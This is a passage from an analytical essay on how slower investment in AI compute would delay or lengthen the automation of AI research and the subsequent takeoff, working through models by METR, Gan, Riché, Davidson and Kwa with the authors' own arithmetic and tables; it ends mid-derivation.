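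Progress is also harder to see in AI companies' daily work. OpenAI's agents now complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to iXBT. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure is 35 per cent. OpenAI cautions that employees may have handed over different tasks as the models improved. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is 80 per cent reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

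Some of this gap comes from the way METR measures task length. Its human testers don't know the project, so they may need up to ten times as long as an expert who does. But that isn't enough to explain the full factor of 33, and Naam argues that the gap is widening.

### Did progress speed up without more compute?

If the time horizon now doubles every four months instead of seven, the proportionality result implies that compute growth must have risen by 75 per cent. Anthropic's models also began improving faster, but apparently for a different reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly they were improving on well-defined tasks. Anthropic's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la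 IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster compute growth wasn't the cause, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

This fits poorly with a model whose only input is experiments. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that METR found these couldn't explain why it lasted. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a near-doubling of speed from extra labour rules out the strongest versions of the view that compute limits research. He still thinks that a compute shortage could start to limit research later, and that many new algorithms may emerge only at larger training scales.

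The evidence has serious weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. If the economists are right, proportionality is more plausible than METR's assessment suggests.

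Even if METR is right, slower compute growth would still slow progress. In the labour version, with compute growing fivefold and staff 1.6-fold a year, the time horizon doubles about 1.6 times a year. Halving compute growth removes about 0.7 doublings a year. Suppose that AI labour raises the total to three doublings a year. The same slowdown still removes 0.7, but that is less than a quarter of the progress instead of nearly half (our arithmetic). The true loss would be larger because a compute slowdown would also slow the growth of AI labour, since AI systems that do research need chips to run on and improve through larger training runs.

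### Which dates have been overtaken?

The trend date of 2029 for AI to complete one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability now looks late. Counting a month as 167 working hours and starting from a 12-hour time horizon in February 2026, we calculate that AI would reach one-month tasks in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months, and in spring 2027 if it doubles every four. If we start from five hours, the bottom of METR's interval, seven-month doubling gives early 2029, so the original date can't quite be ruled out.

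The delayed date of 2033 now looks less plausible, because it depends on compute growth slowing in about 2028, and AI may reach the milestone before then or soon afterwards. Even the most cautious of these starting points gives 2031 if compute growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028.

No evidence has yet confirmed or refuted the slowdown. OpenAI's projections had compute growing quickly until about 2028, so the rapid spending of 2026 is consistent with them. Epoch AI's November figures show training costs still rising fast, and Newsroom America mentions a "blockbuster" IPO by Anthropic, which does not suggest that investors are losing interest.

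However, the 2025 spending path leaves out a growing cost. Whitfill and colleagues count compute for training and experiments but not for running models. According to iXBT, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October 2026 would have cost about $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000 per researcher (our arithmetic). OpenAI's real costs may be lower, but a developer whose funding slows will have to decide how to divide its compute between running these agents and experiments.

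The delay depends on how much progress remains when compute growth slows. This is the most robust part of the argument because it holds whatever the calendar dates are. The table applies it to one-month tasks at 80 per cent reliability, assuming that the time horizon grows half as fast from the start of 2028. The first row starts from Naam's four-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, which we date to March 2026. The second starts from his 16-minute figure for work inside OpenAI, in October 2026.

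| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks: 4 hours | due spring 2029, about 1.3 years late | due at the end of 2027, on time |
| Work inside OpenAI: 16 minutes | due early 2032, about 4 years late | due late 2029, about 2 years late |

These illustrations are our own, and they ignore any further acceleration from AI labour. The OpenAI row may also use a harder milestone, since a month of work for an expert who knows the project is probably harder than a month by METR's measure. The delay caused by the same slowdown differs by two to three years between the two rows. If METR's tasks are a good guide to when AI can take over research, a slowdown from 2028 may come too late to delay the start of automation by much. If performance on ordinary lab work is the better guide, most of the progress is still to come, and the slowdown could delay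 automation by years.

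## Does a later start only move the timeline, or stretch it?

A funding slowdown that delays the automation threshold may also change what happens afterward, which Whitfill and colleagues don't forecast. What happens afterward depends on the developer's state when it reaches the threshold, and a shortage of money will probably change that state.

### When is a delay a pure shift?

In a compute-centric model, the calendar date has no effect of its own. Progress depends on how much compute a developer has, how good its software is and how fast its inputs grow. A delay is therefore a pure shift if the developer begins takeoff with the same compute and the same software as it would have had without the slowdown, and if its compute then grows at the same rate. Every later milestone arrives late by the same amount. (The number of human researchers should match too, although it matters less as AI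 takes over their work.)

The economist Li Gan (2026) derives an exact version of this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. If a lab begins takeoff some months late but devotes as much compute to research at each stage as an undelayed lab would have, it reaches every milestone late by exactly that number of months. In Gan's example, the lab's compute keeps growing fourfold a year while it waits, so after a year it can repeat the original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. A lab that is late because it couldn't afford chips doesn't have this surplus compute.

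A funding slowdown is most likely to change the mix of compute and software. The threshold is a level of effective compute, which fixes the product of the two but not how much each contributes. With growth measured in orders of magnitude a year, and steady rates:

growth in compute by the threshold = distance to threshold × compute growth / (compute growth + software growth)

If both growth rates halve, the fraction stays the same, and the developer reaches the threshold later with the same mix of compute and algorithms. If compute growth falls by a larger proportion than software growth, the developer gets there with fewer chips and better algorithms than it would have without the slowdown. A company could instead reach the threshold with more compute than otherwise if it stopped hiring researchers while chips it had already ordered kept arriving.

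Growth after the threshold could also differ. Investors might return as soon as AI starts automating research, or they might stay away. Even if they return at once, data centres take time to build. An investment slowdown that continues into takeoff makes takeoff longer, even if the developer reached the threshold with the usual mix.

### Why other late starts are a poor guide

Forecasters often discuss whether long timelines go with a fast or a slow takeoff. Their answers don't apply to a funding slowdown, because automation can also come late for reasons unrelated to funding.

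METR's model uses the same path of compute in every simulation, so when automation comes late, the developer has had more years to accumulate chips. In simulations where automation arrives around 2030, compute per coder, counting both humans and AIs, is much lower than today, while in those where it arrives around 2035 it is about the same as today. The later arrival in these simulations comes from harder research or slower automation, with funding unchanged.

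Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI Futures Project's model, also suspects that takeoff after a long wait would be extremely fast, because vast amounts of compute would have piled up and the first methods to cross the threshold would use it inefficiently. But in the model, shorter timelines tend to go with faster takeoffs. Some of its parameters strengthen the effect of automation both before and after the Automated Coder, and the modellers also assumed that AI which improves quickly at coding tends to improve quickly at choosing research directions. This correlation reflects how uncertain parameters vary together, so it doesn't show that delaying AI by cutting its funding would slow the takeoff.

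Kokotajlo's argument about accumulated compute can still be reversed. If a developer is late because compute did not accumulate, it has fewer chips at the threshold and uses them more efficiently, and both would tend to slow its takeoff. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* supports this with the opposite case. In that model, raising investment early affects takeoff speed in a similar way to pausing software progress. Either way, a developer reaches a given capability with more compute and less advanced software, and a larger stock of chips can run more AI researchers at the start of takeoff.

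### Gan's takeoff calibration

Putting numbers on the stretch requires a rule for how fast AI improves during takeoff. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper about competition between AI labs, uses a simple one:

speed of capability gain = φ(F) × (research compute)^ε

The capability index F is 0 at the Automated Coder and 1 at "top-expert-dominating AI", which surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The function φ(F) is the productivity of research that uses AI of capability F. Gan sets it to rise tenfold between the two milestones, so research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. The compute elasticity ε is 1/2, as in the first section's examples.

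Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that half of it goes to capability research, then chooses the remaining constant so that takeoff lasts 18 months. During that time compute grows eightfold, which makes research 2.8 times as fast. Better AI multiplies this by ten, so research is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The first half of the capability range takes about 15 months, and the second half takes only three.

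Gan assumed the elasticity and the tenfold gain, and took the 18 months from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project that uses the figure "for the sake of example". According to Gan, the project's published forecasts for the same stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months, but 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Dividing both sides of the equation by φ(F) and integrating over the whole takeoff leaves one side that depends only on the capability range to be covered. Every takeoff across that range therefore needs the same total input from compute, however long it takes to supply. With ε at 1/2, the input arrives at a rate proportional to the square root of compute, and in the baseline this rate doubles every year. Over 18 months, the total equals 2.64 years of input at the starting rate.

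Let q be the developer's compute at the threshold as a fraction of what it would have been without the slowdown, and let T be the length of takeoff in years. If compute grows fourfold a year during takeoff, T follows from:

√q × (2^T − 1) / 0.693 = 2.64

If compute grows only twofold a year, its square root doubles every two years, and the equation becomes:

√q × (2^(T/2) − 1) / 0.347 = 2.64

With fourfold growth, T is 18 months when q is 1, as expected. When q is 1/2, T is 22.1 months, which matches the figure Gan reports for a lab that halves the share of its compute devoted to research. Halving that share has the same effect on research compute as halving the stock.

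### Five cases

This example is our own arithmetic with invented starting values. In it, AI needs 3.6 more orders of magnitude of effective compute to reach the Automated Coder threshold. Without a slowdown, compute and software each grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude (about fourfold) a year, so AI reaches the threshold in three years. By then, compute and software have each grown 63-fold.

In the slowdown, compute growth falls immediately to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, or twofold. The example assumes that before the threshold, software either keeps growing at its old rate or its growth rate also halves immediately. After the threshold, compute either returns at once to fourfold annual growth or continues to double each year. In every case, takeoff follows Gan's calibration and the developer devotes half its compute to research.

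| Case | Threshold | Compute at threshold (today = 1) | Software at threshold (today = 1) | Length of takeoff | End of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 years | 63 | 63 | 18 months | 4.5 years |
| Software unaffected, compute growth recovers | 4 years | 16 | 251 | 26.6 months | 6.2 years |
| Software unaffected, no recovery | 4 years | 16 | 251 | 36 months | 7 years |
| Software growth halved, compute growth recovers | 6 years | 63 | 63 | 18 months | 7.5 years |
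| Software growth halved, no recovery | 6 years | 63 | 63 | 22.5 months | 7.9 years |

If software is unaffected, effective compute grows by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year and AI reaches the threshold only one year late. But after four years of slow growth, the developer reaches the threshold with a quarter of the compute it has there in the baseline, so research runs at half its baseline speed when takeoff begins. If compute growth recovers, takeoff lasts 26.6 months, which is less than twice as long as in the baseline. Without a recovery, the contribution of compute also grows half as fast, so every stage takes exactly twice as long.

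If software growth halves too, AI reaches the threshold three years late. By then the developer has accumulated as much compute as it would have had at the threshold in the baseline. If growth recovers, all the conditions for a pure shift hold and takeoff lasts 18 months, compared with 22.5 months if it doesn't recover.

The assumption that gives the shorter delay before the threshold therefore gives the longer takeoff after it, because faster software progress gets AI to the threshold sooner and leaves the developer less time to accumulate chips. Forecasters who look only at when automation begins will see a large difference between the two software assumptions, one year of delay against three, but the difference shrinks by the end of takeoff. If software is unaffected and compute growth doesn't recover, the total delay is 2.5 years, of which 1.5 come after AI has automated coding. If software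 growth is halved and compute growth recovers, the total delay is three years, all of it before AI has automated coding.

A stretch adds most of its time early in takeoff. With a quarter of the compute and a recovery, the first half of Gan's capability range takes 23 months instead of 15, while the second half takes 3.6 months instead of 2.9. Even without a recovery, the second half takes less than six months. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that limiting research to a fixed share of a company's compute would add most of the extra time at relatively low capability levels, though a slowdown would be more valuable later, when AI is more dangerous and could also contribute more to safety research.

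A delay instead shortens takeoff if compute keeps growing. If a lab in Gan's calibration waited at the threshold for a year while its compute quadrupled, and then used its normal research share, takeoff would last 11 months instead of 18 (our arithmetic). In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) finds the same mechanism in a pause between two countries. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed research at the start of the pause. If it resumed after two years, it would need only 5.74 months, because its compute kept growing during the pause even though its AI didn't improve.

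### What happens between the two software assumptions?

Software progress slows only gradually after compute growth slows, so neither assumption about software is realistic. The law of software progress gives an intermediate case. We reuse the first section's values, with ε and β at 0.5 and no research labour.

AI then reaches the threshold after about 5.1 years. The developer has 55 per cent of its baseline compute and 1.8 times its baseline software. Takeoff lasts 21.6 months if compute growth recovers and 27.9 months if it doesn't. In this case, a slowdown delays takeoff by about two years and lengthens it by four to ten months.

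The law of software progress also shows why the pure shift in the table is a special case. If we ignore labour, software growth at the threshold depends on compute relative to the difficulty of further improvements. A developer that reached the threshold with the same mix of compute and software as in the baseline would therefore have the same software growth rate. Growth would be lower only if the developer had less compute and more software than in the baseline, or if the slowdown had also reduced its research staff.

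While software adjusts to a slowdown, it progresses faster than the proportionality result in the previous section implies, and the lead it gains over compute persists afterwards. With our values, even after a very long slowdown, a developer would reach the threshold with half the compute and twice the software. The gap to this mix halves every two years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate a faster adjustment, which would make the outcome depend less on how soon the threshold arrives.

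The distance to the threshold matters more. If the threshold is 1.2 orders of magnitude away instead of 3.6, and software is unaffected, the slowdown delays it by four months. The developer still has 63 per cent of the baseline compute, and takeoff lasts 20.7 months if investment recovers. If investment doesn't recover, takeoff lasts 26.5 months, and the slowdown adds about twice as much time during takeoff as it does beforehand. In that case, an investment slowdown shortly before automation would matter mainly if it continued.

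A brief slowdown affects both periods less. If compute growth halves for only one year of the original example and then returns to its old rate, with software unaffected, AI reaches the threshold three months late and takeoff lasts 20 months. The developer doesn't make up the compute it failed to accumulate that year, because that would require growth faster than the old rate.

### How much depends on the chosen numbers?

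We are more confident in the direction of the result than in the number of months. The table below shows our own calculations for the case with unaffected software under other assumptions. For each, we adjusted the research constant so that the baseline takeoff has the stated length.

| Changed assumption | Baseline takeoff | With recovery | Without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 26.6 months | 36 months |
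| ε = 0.25 | 18 months | 23.4 months | 27.2 months |
| ε = 0.7 | 18 months | 28.1 months | 41.4 months |
| Compute initially grows 2.6-fold a year | 18 months | 27.3 months | 34.4 months |
| Slower takeoff | 36 months | 46.9 months | 72 months |

The compute elasticity (ε) has a large effect when growth doesn't recover. With ε at 0.25, research can do fairly well with fewer chips, and the takeoff takes about 1.5 times as long as the baseline. With ε at 0.7, near the middle of METR's range, it takes more than twice as long. Starting from METR's slower rate of compute growth makes little difference.

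Gan uses the 36-month baseline, the slow case, as a check. With a recovery, the takeoff is 30 per cent longer than this baseline, compared with 48 per cent for the shorter baseline, because renewed compute growth has more time to make up for a poor start.

A developer could also respond to the shortage by moving compute from customers to capability research. In Gan's calibration, 45 per cent of compute serves customers and 5 per cent goes to safety research. If a developer with a quarter of the baseline compute moved the customers' entire share, it would nearly double its research compute, and takeoff with a recovery would last 22.4 months instead of 26.6, removing about half of the stretch. But the developer would lose its customer revenue just when outside funding was scarce, so few companies could do this for long.

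### What the example leaves out

Gan's equation includes research compute and capability, but not the level of software. In the cases where software is unaffected, the developer begins takeoff with four times as much software as in the baseline. Accounting for this difference could change the result in either direction.

Better software could replace some of the missing chips. METR's model assumes that the efficiency of training AI and the efficiency of running it improve at the same rate. On that assumption, every developer at the threshold can run about the same number of AI researchers, because the number depends on effective compute. Only compute for experiments is short. If half of Gan's elasticity reflects the value of running AI researchers, and better software fully makes up for the missing chips that would have run them, research starts at 71 per cent of its baseline speed instead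 of 50 per cent. Takeoff with a recovery then lasts 22.1 months.

Rising difficulty would instead lengthen takeoff. With β at 0.5, four times as much software makes further software progress half as fast. If this penalty applied to all research throughout takeoff, a takeoff with a recovery would last about 37 months instead of 26.6. That is probably an overestimate, since a recovery would gradually bring the mix back towards the baseline. This leaves a wide range of 22 to 37 months, which the available evidence does not narrow much.

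Difficulty could also rise during takeoff, in the baseline as well as after a slowdown. Gan's productivity term only rises, which means the benefit from better AI always outweighs the exhaustion of easy ideas. In METR's sensitivity analysis, β and the speed at which capability turns into automation influence the date of 99 per cent automation more than any other parameters. If difficulty rose quickly, the sudden acceleration in the last months of Gan's takeoff might not happen, and the extra time from a slowdown would be less concentrated at the beginning.

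The example also treats automation as happening all at once, although AI gives some help before the Automated Coder, and slower compute growth delays part of that help. Software progress is then less likely to continue unaffected, so gradual automation brings the example closer to a case where the threshold arrives later, with a more familiar mix of compute and software. Gradual automation also makes it harder to distinguish a shift from a stretch, because part of the acceleration happens before the defined start of takeoff.

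The five cases also leave out hardware research. Each assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate, even though AI capable of automating software research might also design better chips or help factories make more of them. The AI Futures Project's model has the same gap. Eli Lifland, another of the people behind it, expects hardware research and production to respond more slowly than software, but thinks automating them might make a substantial difference within a year. If he is right, the three-year takeoff is the least realistic of the five, because it requires compute growth to stay low for three years while AI becomes better than the people who design chips.

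## Could slower funding now lead to a faster takeoff later?

In the previous section's five cases, compute growth after the threshold at best returned to its old rate, but it could also exceed that rate. Investors who held back still have their money, and once AI is visibly doing the work of researchers, they might spend it much faster than they otherwise would have. A funding slowdown would then make takeoff both later and more abrupt.

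### Room to spend

Davidson's toy model is the simplest version of this argument. It assumes that developers can raise the largest training run's share of the world's chips about tenfold, but only once. Takeoff spans four orders of magnitude, and other progress covers 0.4 a year. If developers raise the share before takeoff, takeoff lasts ten years. If they wait until takeoff has begun, the increase covers one of the four orders of magnitude, and takeoff lasts 7.5 years.

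Developers who spend early start takeoff 2.5 years sooner, because a tenfold larger training run advances AI as much as 2.5 years of other progress. By our arithmetic, which assumes AI contributes nothing to research, takeoff ends on the same date either way. Slower funding therefore gives people 2.5 fewer years with AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive tasks, and 2.5 more years with weaker AI.

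This calculation assumes that money only enlarges the training run. Early money also pays for experiments that improve software and for factories that make later chips, so withholding it would probably delay the end of takeoff too.

### Riché's model of overhangs

Maxime Riché expected early investment to soften takeoff, but changed his mind after building the model in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*. The model adds up training spending, computing per dollar and software efficiency, each measured in orders of magnitude. Each has limited room to grow, which he calls an overhang. Takeoff starts when the sum reaches a fixed level, at which AI can automate more than about 90 per cent of cognitive work, and ends when all three overhangs run out.

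Because this level is fixed, a developer who has used up more of one overhang must have used up less of the others. Heavy early spending leaves little room to increase spending at the threshold but a lot of room to improve software, and slow spending does the reverse. Whether slower funding leads to a faster takeoff depends on which kind of room developers can use faster once takeoff begins. In Riché's model, that is software, which has both the largest overhang and the shortest delays.

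Heavy spending on training also gives a developer more AI researchers, because the computer that trained a model can then run copies of it. If spending rises a hundredfold and the training run takes as long as before, the computer can run ten times as many copies. Riché assumes that extra copies bring diminishing returns, so ten times as many do only about three times as much research. Research speed therefore rises with the fourth root of spending.

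When he assumed that developers use up the spending overhang three times as fast before takeoff, the peak speed of takeoff rose from 24 orders of magnitude a year in the baseline to 52. Without the extra AI researchers, it rose only from 25.5 to 28, so nearly all of the effect comes from the number of AI copies and very little from the unused software gains. Under the fourth-root rule, copies can double research speed only if spending at the threshold is 16 times as high. A developer with a quarter of the baseline compute, as in one of the previous section's cases, would still do research at 71 per cent of the baseline speed (our arithmetic).

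Riché warns that his figures are "much more illustrative than predictive" and that the relative increase matters more than the absolute numbers. Even in his baseline, growth in effective compute peaks at about 19 times its present rate. He set several parameters arbitrarily, including a hundredfold jump at takeoff in how fast developers use up the overhangs. Growth peaks right at the start of takeoff and slows as the overhangs run out, so the peak is a poor guide to how long takeoff lasts. He thinks he may have greatly overestimated the effect of AI copies, partly because techniques that make a model work longer on each problem leave less compute for other copies. The advantage shrinks further if better software also makes AI cheaper to run, as it does in METR's model.

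His argument has an exception for long timelines. If training budgets would reach their ceiling before takeoff anyway, spending more now gives people longer to study capable models without changing the speed of takeoff, as long as it doesn't shift the balance between hardware and software progress. By the same reasoning, a funding slowdown wouldn't change the speed of takeoff if investors fully made up for it before the threshold.

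To check his model, Riché raised the growth rate of spending on compute in the Full Takeoff Model, and the maximum speed of takeoff rose as he had predicted. He concludes that the two models plausibly agree on the direction of the effect, but that this isn't enough to show that his own is correct. The check is even weaker evidence about early funding, because he raised growth both before and after wake-up, so some of the acceleration may come from faster spending during takeoff. A better test would change only the growth rate before wake-up.

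A commenter on his post objected that the room for spending isn't fixed. The largest possible training run grows as the world makes more AI chips, and the commenter estimated that this room doubles every couple of years. Spending quickly now would give it less time to grow. At that pace, a two-year delay adds only 0.3 orders of magnitude of room (our arithmetic), compared with the four that Riché assumes in total, so the objection matters mainly for long delays. It also depends on somebody continuing to buy chips, as would happen if developers put off large training runs while the rest of the industry expanded. If the whole industry cuts its orders, chipmakers have little reason to build factories, and the room grows slowly or not at all.

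The two arguments also partly cover different periods, since Riché's takeoff starts when Davidson's is nearly over. Slower funding could shorten the time it takes to go from 20 to 100 per cent automation and still lower the peak speed afterwards.

### Fewer chips, paused research or slower software

Because extra investment and a pause in software research can have similar effects on takeoff, a forecast has to specify what slows down.

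The table uses the previous section's starting values and Gan's calibration, with compute growing fourfold a year throughout takeoff. These are our own calculations.

| What happens before the threshold | Threshold | Compute at threshold (today = 1) | Software at threshold (today = 1) | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 3 years | 63 | 63 | 18 months |
| Investors buy fewer chips (compute doubles each year) | 4 years | 16 | 251 | 26.6 months |
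| Developers pause research for a year while chips accumulate | 3.5 years | 126 | 32 | 14.4 months |
| Only software research slows (software doubles each year) | 4 years | 251 | 16 | 11.2 months |

Buying fewer chips and slowing software research each delay the threshold by a year, but takeoff lasts more than twice as long with fewer chips as with slower software research. The year-long pause delays the threshold by only six months because the chips that arrive during the pause allow a larger training run as soon as it ends. Gan's equation ignores the level of software, so the exact lengths are uncertain.

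A pause delays a developer's progress while chips keep arriving, so the developer reaches every later capability level with more compute. A funding slowdown also delays progress, but by making chips arrive more slowly. The extra time fully makes up for the slower supply of chips only if software progress slows in proportion.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Gan applies this to a pause agreed between two countries. Suppose the leading country stops capability research for 36 months, just after AI has automated coding. Its compute doubles every six months and is 64 times as large by the end, which makes research eight times as fast with the same AI. The country then needs 3.6 months to reach AI that surpasses top experts, compared with 18 months at full speed without a pause, so the three-year pause delays that milestone by less than two years.

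Gan assumes that compute keeps growing at its old rate during the pause. By our arithmetic, the remaining climb would take 8.6 months if compute instead doubled only once a year until the restart, and the full 18 months if it didn't grow at all. A funding slowdown during a pause would therefore prevent much of the later acceleration.

Slower compute growth might also help the agreement last. Each country has to be able to respond before a secret programme by the other becomes decisive, and growing compute shortens the time available. In Gan's main example, where compute doubles every six months, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. If compute doubles every three months, this happens after 10.9 months.

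Companies will keep buying chips during a pause only if they have some other use for them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as one pool that it can direct to research or to customers and reports that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Chips that serve customers during a pause could move to research afterward. But Anthropic also warns in the filing that some of its infrastructure may suit it poorly if its needs change.

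Developers could also cut back on research without stopping it. Gan points out that with a compute elasticity of 1/2, halving the share of compute used for research lowers the pace of research to 71 per cent of its previous level. If total compute doubles every six months, the developer's research compute returns to its old amount half a year later.

### Would investors come back?

In *GATE*, investment depends on expected returns. A planner for the whole economy divides output between consumption and investment in chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as machinery. It chooses the plan that maximizes the present value of people's consumption. The planner buys more chips if the work AI does with them adds more to later consumption than the chips cost today. Only future returns count, so if an outside shock interrupted AI investment for two years without changing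 those returns, the planner would resume investing as soon as the shock ended.

Two things would slow the recovery from a funding slump. Chips depreciate by 30 per cent a year, so without new purchases the stock halves in 2.3 years. Rapid expansion is also disproportionately expensive. In this model, the extra cost depends on the size of the order relative to the existing stock, so a slump that shrinks the stock makes the rebound more expensive. For illustration, if we set the cost exponent to 3 and the adjustment parameter to one year, buying chips at a yearly rate equal to the existing stock costs 2.3 times their basic price. After a slump that has halved the stock, buying the same number of chips a year costs 4.3 times the basic price.

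An optional version of *GATE* adds uncertainty about whether AI will ever automate all tasks. The planner considers several possible paths, some of which level off early, and rules these out as larger models automate more work. Suppose it starts out giving equal probability to automation stopping at 20 per cent of tasks, stopping at 50 per cent and continuing to the end. The probability of full automation rises from a third to a half when AI passes 20 per cent, and to certainty when it passes 50 per cent. Each increase encourages more investment. A slowdown delays these increases because the planner learns only by training larger models. Slower funding similarly postpones wake-up in the Full Takeoff Model.

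Full automation always turns out to be possible in this version, so it can't represent a slump caused by investors' justified disappointment, which would probably last longest. The model also leaves out competition and interest rates, so no AI company in it can lose access to credit. Epoch AI itself doubts the model's result that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI today.

Real investors are likely to be more careful. Epoch AI expects them to scale up about tenfold at a time, selling the resulting products and checking the returns before paying for the next step. Each step takes longer than the last because larger orders run into slower parts of the supply chain.

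| What the money has to pay for | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

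From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time, although later in the same analysis it uses eight months and considers four months plausible. When OpenAI's compute was worth a little over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, the trend pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, or around 2035 after allowing for lead times.

Lead times limit how much a late rebound in investment can shorten takeoff. For the developer in the table of slowdowns who reaches the threshold with a quarter of the baseline compute, takeoff lasts 26.6 months if compute growth recovers at once and 36 if it never does. If investors commit new money at the threshold but the chips take a year to arrive, takeoff lasts 31 months. If the chips take two years, it lasts 34.4 months, less than two months shorter than with no recovery (our arithmetic).

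Developers may find ways around these delays. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a project of that size typically takes one to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the funding. AI and robots might speed up design and construction once automation is well advanced, but Epoch AI regards this as very speculative and doesn't expect lead times to shrink enough to prevent a slowdown. Developers could also rent existing chips, some of which might be idle and cheap after a slump, but according to the figures above, renting has been quick mainly for small orders.

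The same lead times delay the effects of a crash. Discussing a possible sharp fall in AI stocks, Benjamin Todd pointed out that past investment has already determined much of the coming growth in compute. If companies cut spending now, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then new advances could have attracted more money. This persuaded a reader who had worried that falling investment and slower progress would reinforce each other.

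Todd adds that share prices can crash without investment falling much, because the big cloud companies' revenues don't depend heavily on the business cycle. He finds this less reassuring than he once did, since these companies now spend more relative to their revenues and appear to borrow more of the money.

If investors cut chip orders, the shortage starts later, because chips ordered earlier keep arriving. It also continues after investment recovers, because new orders take time to fill. Suppose, for illustration, that orders fall in 2028 and recover in 2030, and that chips take two years to arrive. Compute then grows slowly from 2030 to 2032. If AI reaches the automation threshold in 2030, the slump hardly delays the start of takeoff, but the chip shortage occurs during takeoff and lengthens it.

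### How strong would the rebound have to be?

The arguments for and against a faster takeoff make different assumptions about what drives it. In Davidson's toy model, capability rises as the largest training run grows, so unused room for growth is an advantage. In Gan's equation, capability rises through research, and the pace of research depends on how many chips the developer already has, so unused room for growth is just a shortage of chips. Both mechanisms probably operate in reality, and their relative importance depends on how much of the progress comes from AI doing research.

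If research matters more, slower funding speeds up takeoff only after an extreme rebound. The developer with a quarter of the baseline compute would need its compute to grow about 17-fold a year, instead of fourfold, to match the baseline takeoff of 18 months. If the baseline takeoff lasts three years, eightfold growth would be enough (our arithmetic, using Gan's calibration). In the Full Takeoff Model, spending on the largest run grows 2.6-fold a year at first after wake-up. With chips improving at their present rate, compute would then grow slightly less than fourfold a year.

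If larger training runs matter more, the rebound can be much weaker. Developers who spent early might reach their limit just as takeoff begins, while those who spent late could still expand quickly by taking chips from other uses. This is most plausible if takeoff lasts many years, leaving enough time to build data centres, and AI contributes little to research.

Slower funding seems more likely to lengthen a takeoff of one to three years than to shorten it, because much of the money that arrives at the threshold would come too late to speed it up. The main exception is a rebound in funding that starts a few years before the threshold. Investors might well react that early, since wake-up comes before takeoff in the Full Takeoff Model, but they would then have to buy chips faster than they would have without the slowdown.

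## What does a slowdown do while research is only partly automated?

Most of the calculations so far assume that AI contributes little to research before the threshold and a great deal after it. Real AI companies are somewhere in between. The eight-parameter model that Thomas Kwa wrote for METR suits this period better, because its automated share of research rises gradually and never quite reaches 100 per cent.

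### Kwa's two equations

The first section introduced the model's equation for software progress, in which people work only on the tasks that AI can't yet do:

growth rate of S = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ε / S^β

A second equation determines the automated share f. In a simpler but equivalent form, it reads:

f / (1 − f) = (S × C / E)^v

The left side is the ratio of automated tasks to tasks that people still do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks, and v is the speed of automation. With v at 0.35, near the middle of Kwa's range, each tenfold rise in effective compute multiplies the ratio by 2.2. Starting from half the tasks, AI can do 69 per cent after one such rise, 83 per cent after two and 92 per cent after three (our arithmetic).

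| Parameter | Kwa's value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Automated share f in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| Speed of automation v | 0.24–0.67 |
| Labour's part of the combined weight, α / (α + ε) | 12–35% |
| Combined weight of labour and compute, α + ε | 0.8–1 |
| Difficulty exponent β | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour L | doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
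| Compute C | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

Kwa runs the model many times, drawing the uncertain values at random from these ranges. The median date for 99 per cent automation is in 2032 (he gives the middle of the year in one place and the end in another). In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its present level. He calls the parameter values educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact dates. He also doubts that anyone can test the model against past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

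He is more confident about the general picture. In the same note for METR, he writes that any reasonable model will probably predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. His example of a wall combines slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030, which a funding slowdown would cause, with a lack of new architectures and of useful new things to spend resources on.

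### What automation amplifies

We used Kwa's equations to derive a simple formula for how fast effective compute grows in the long run. All growth rates in the derivation are continuous.

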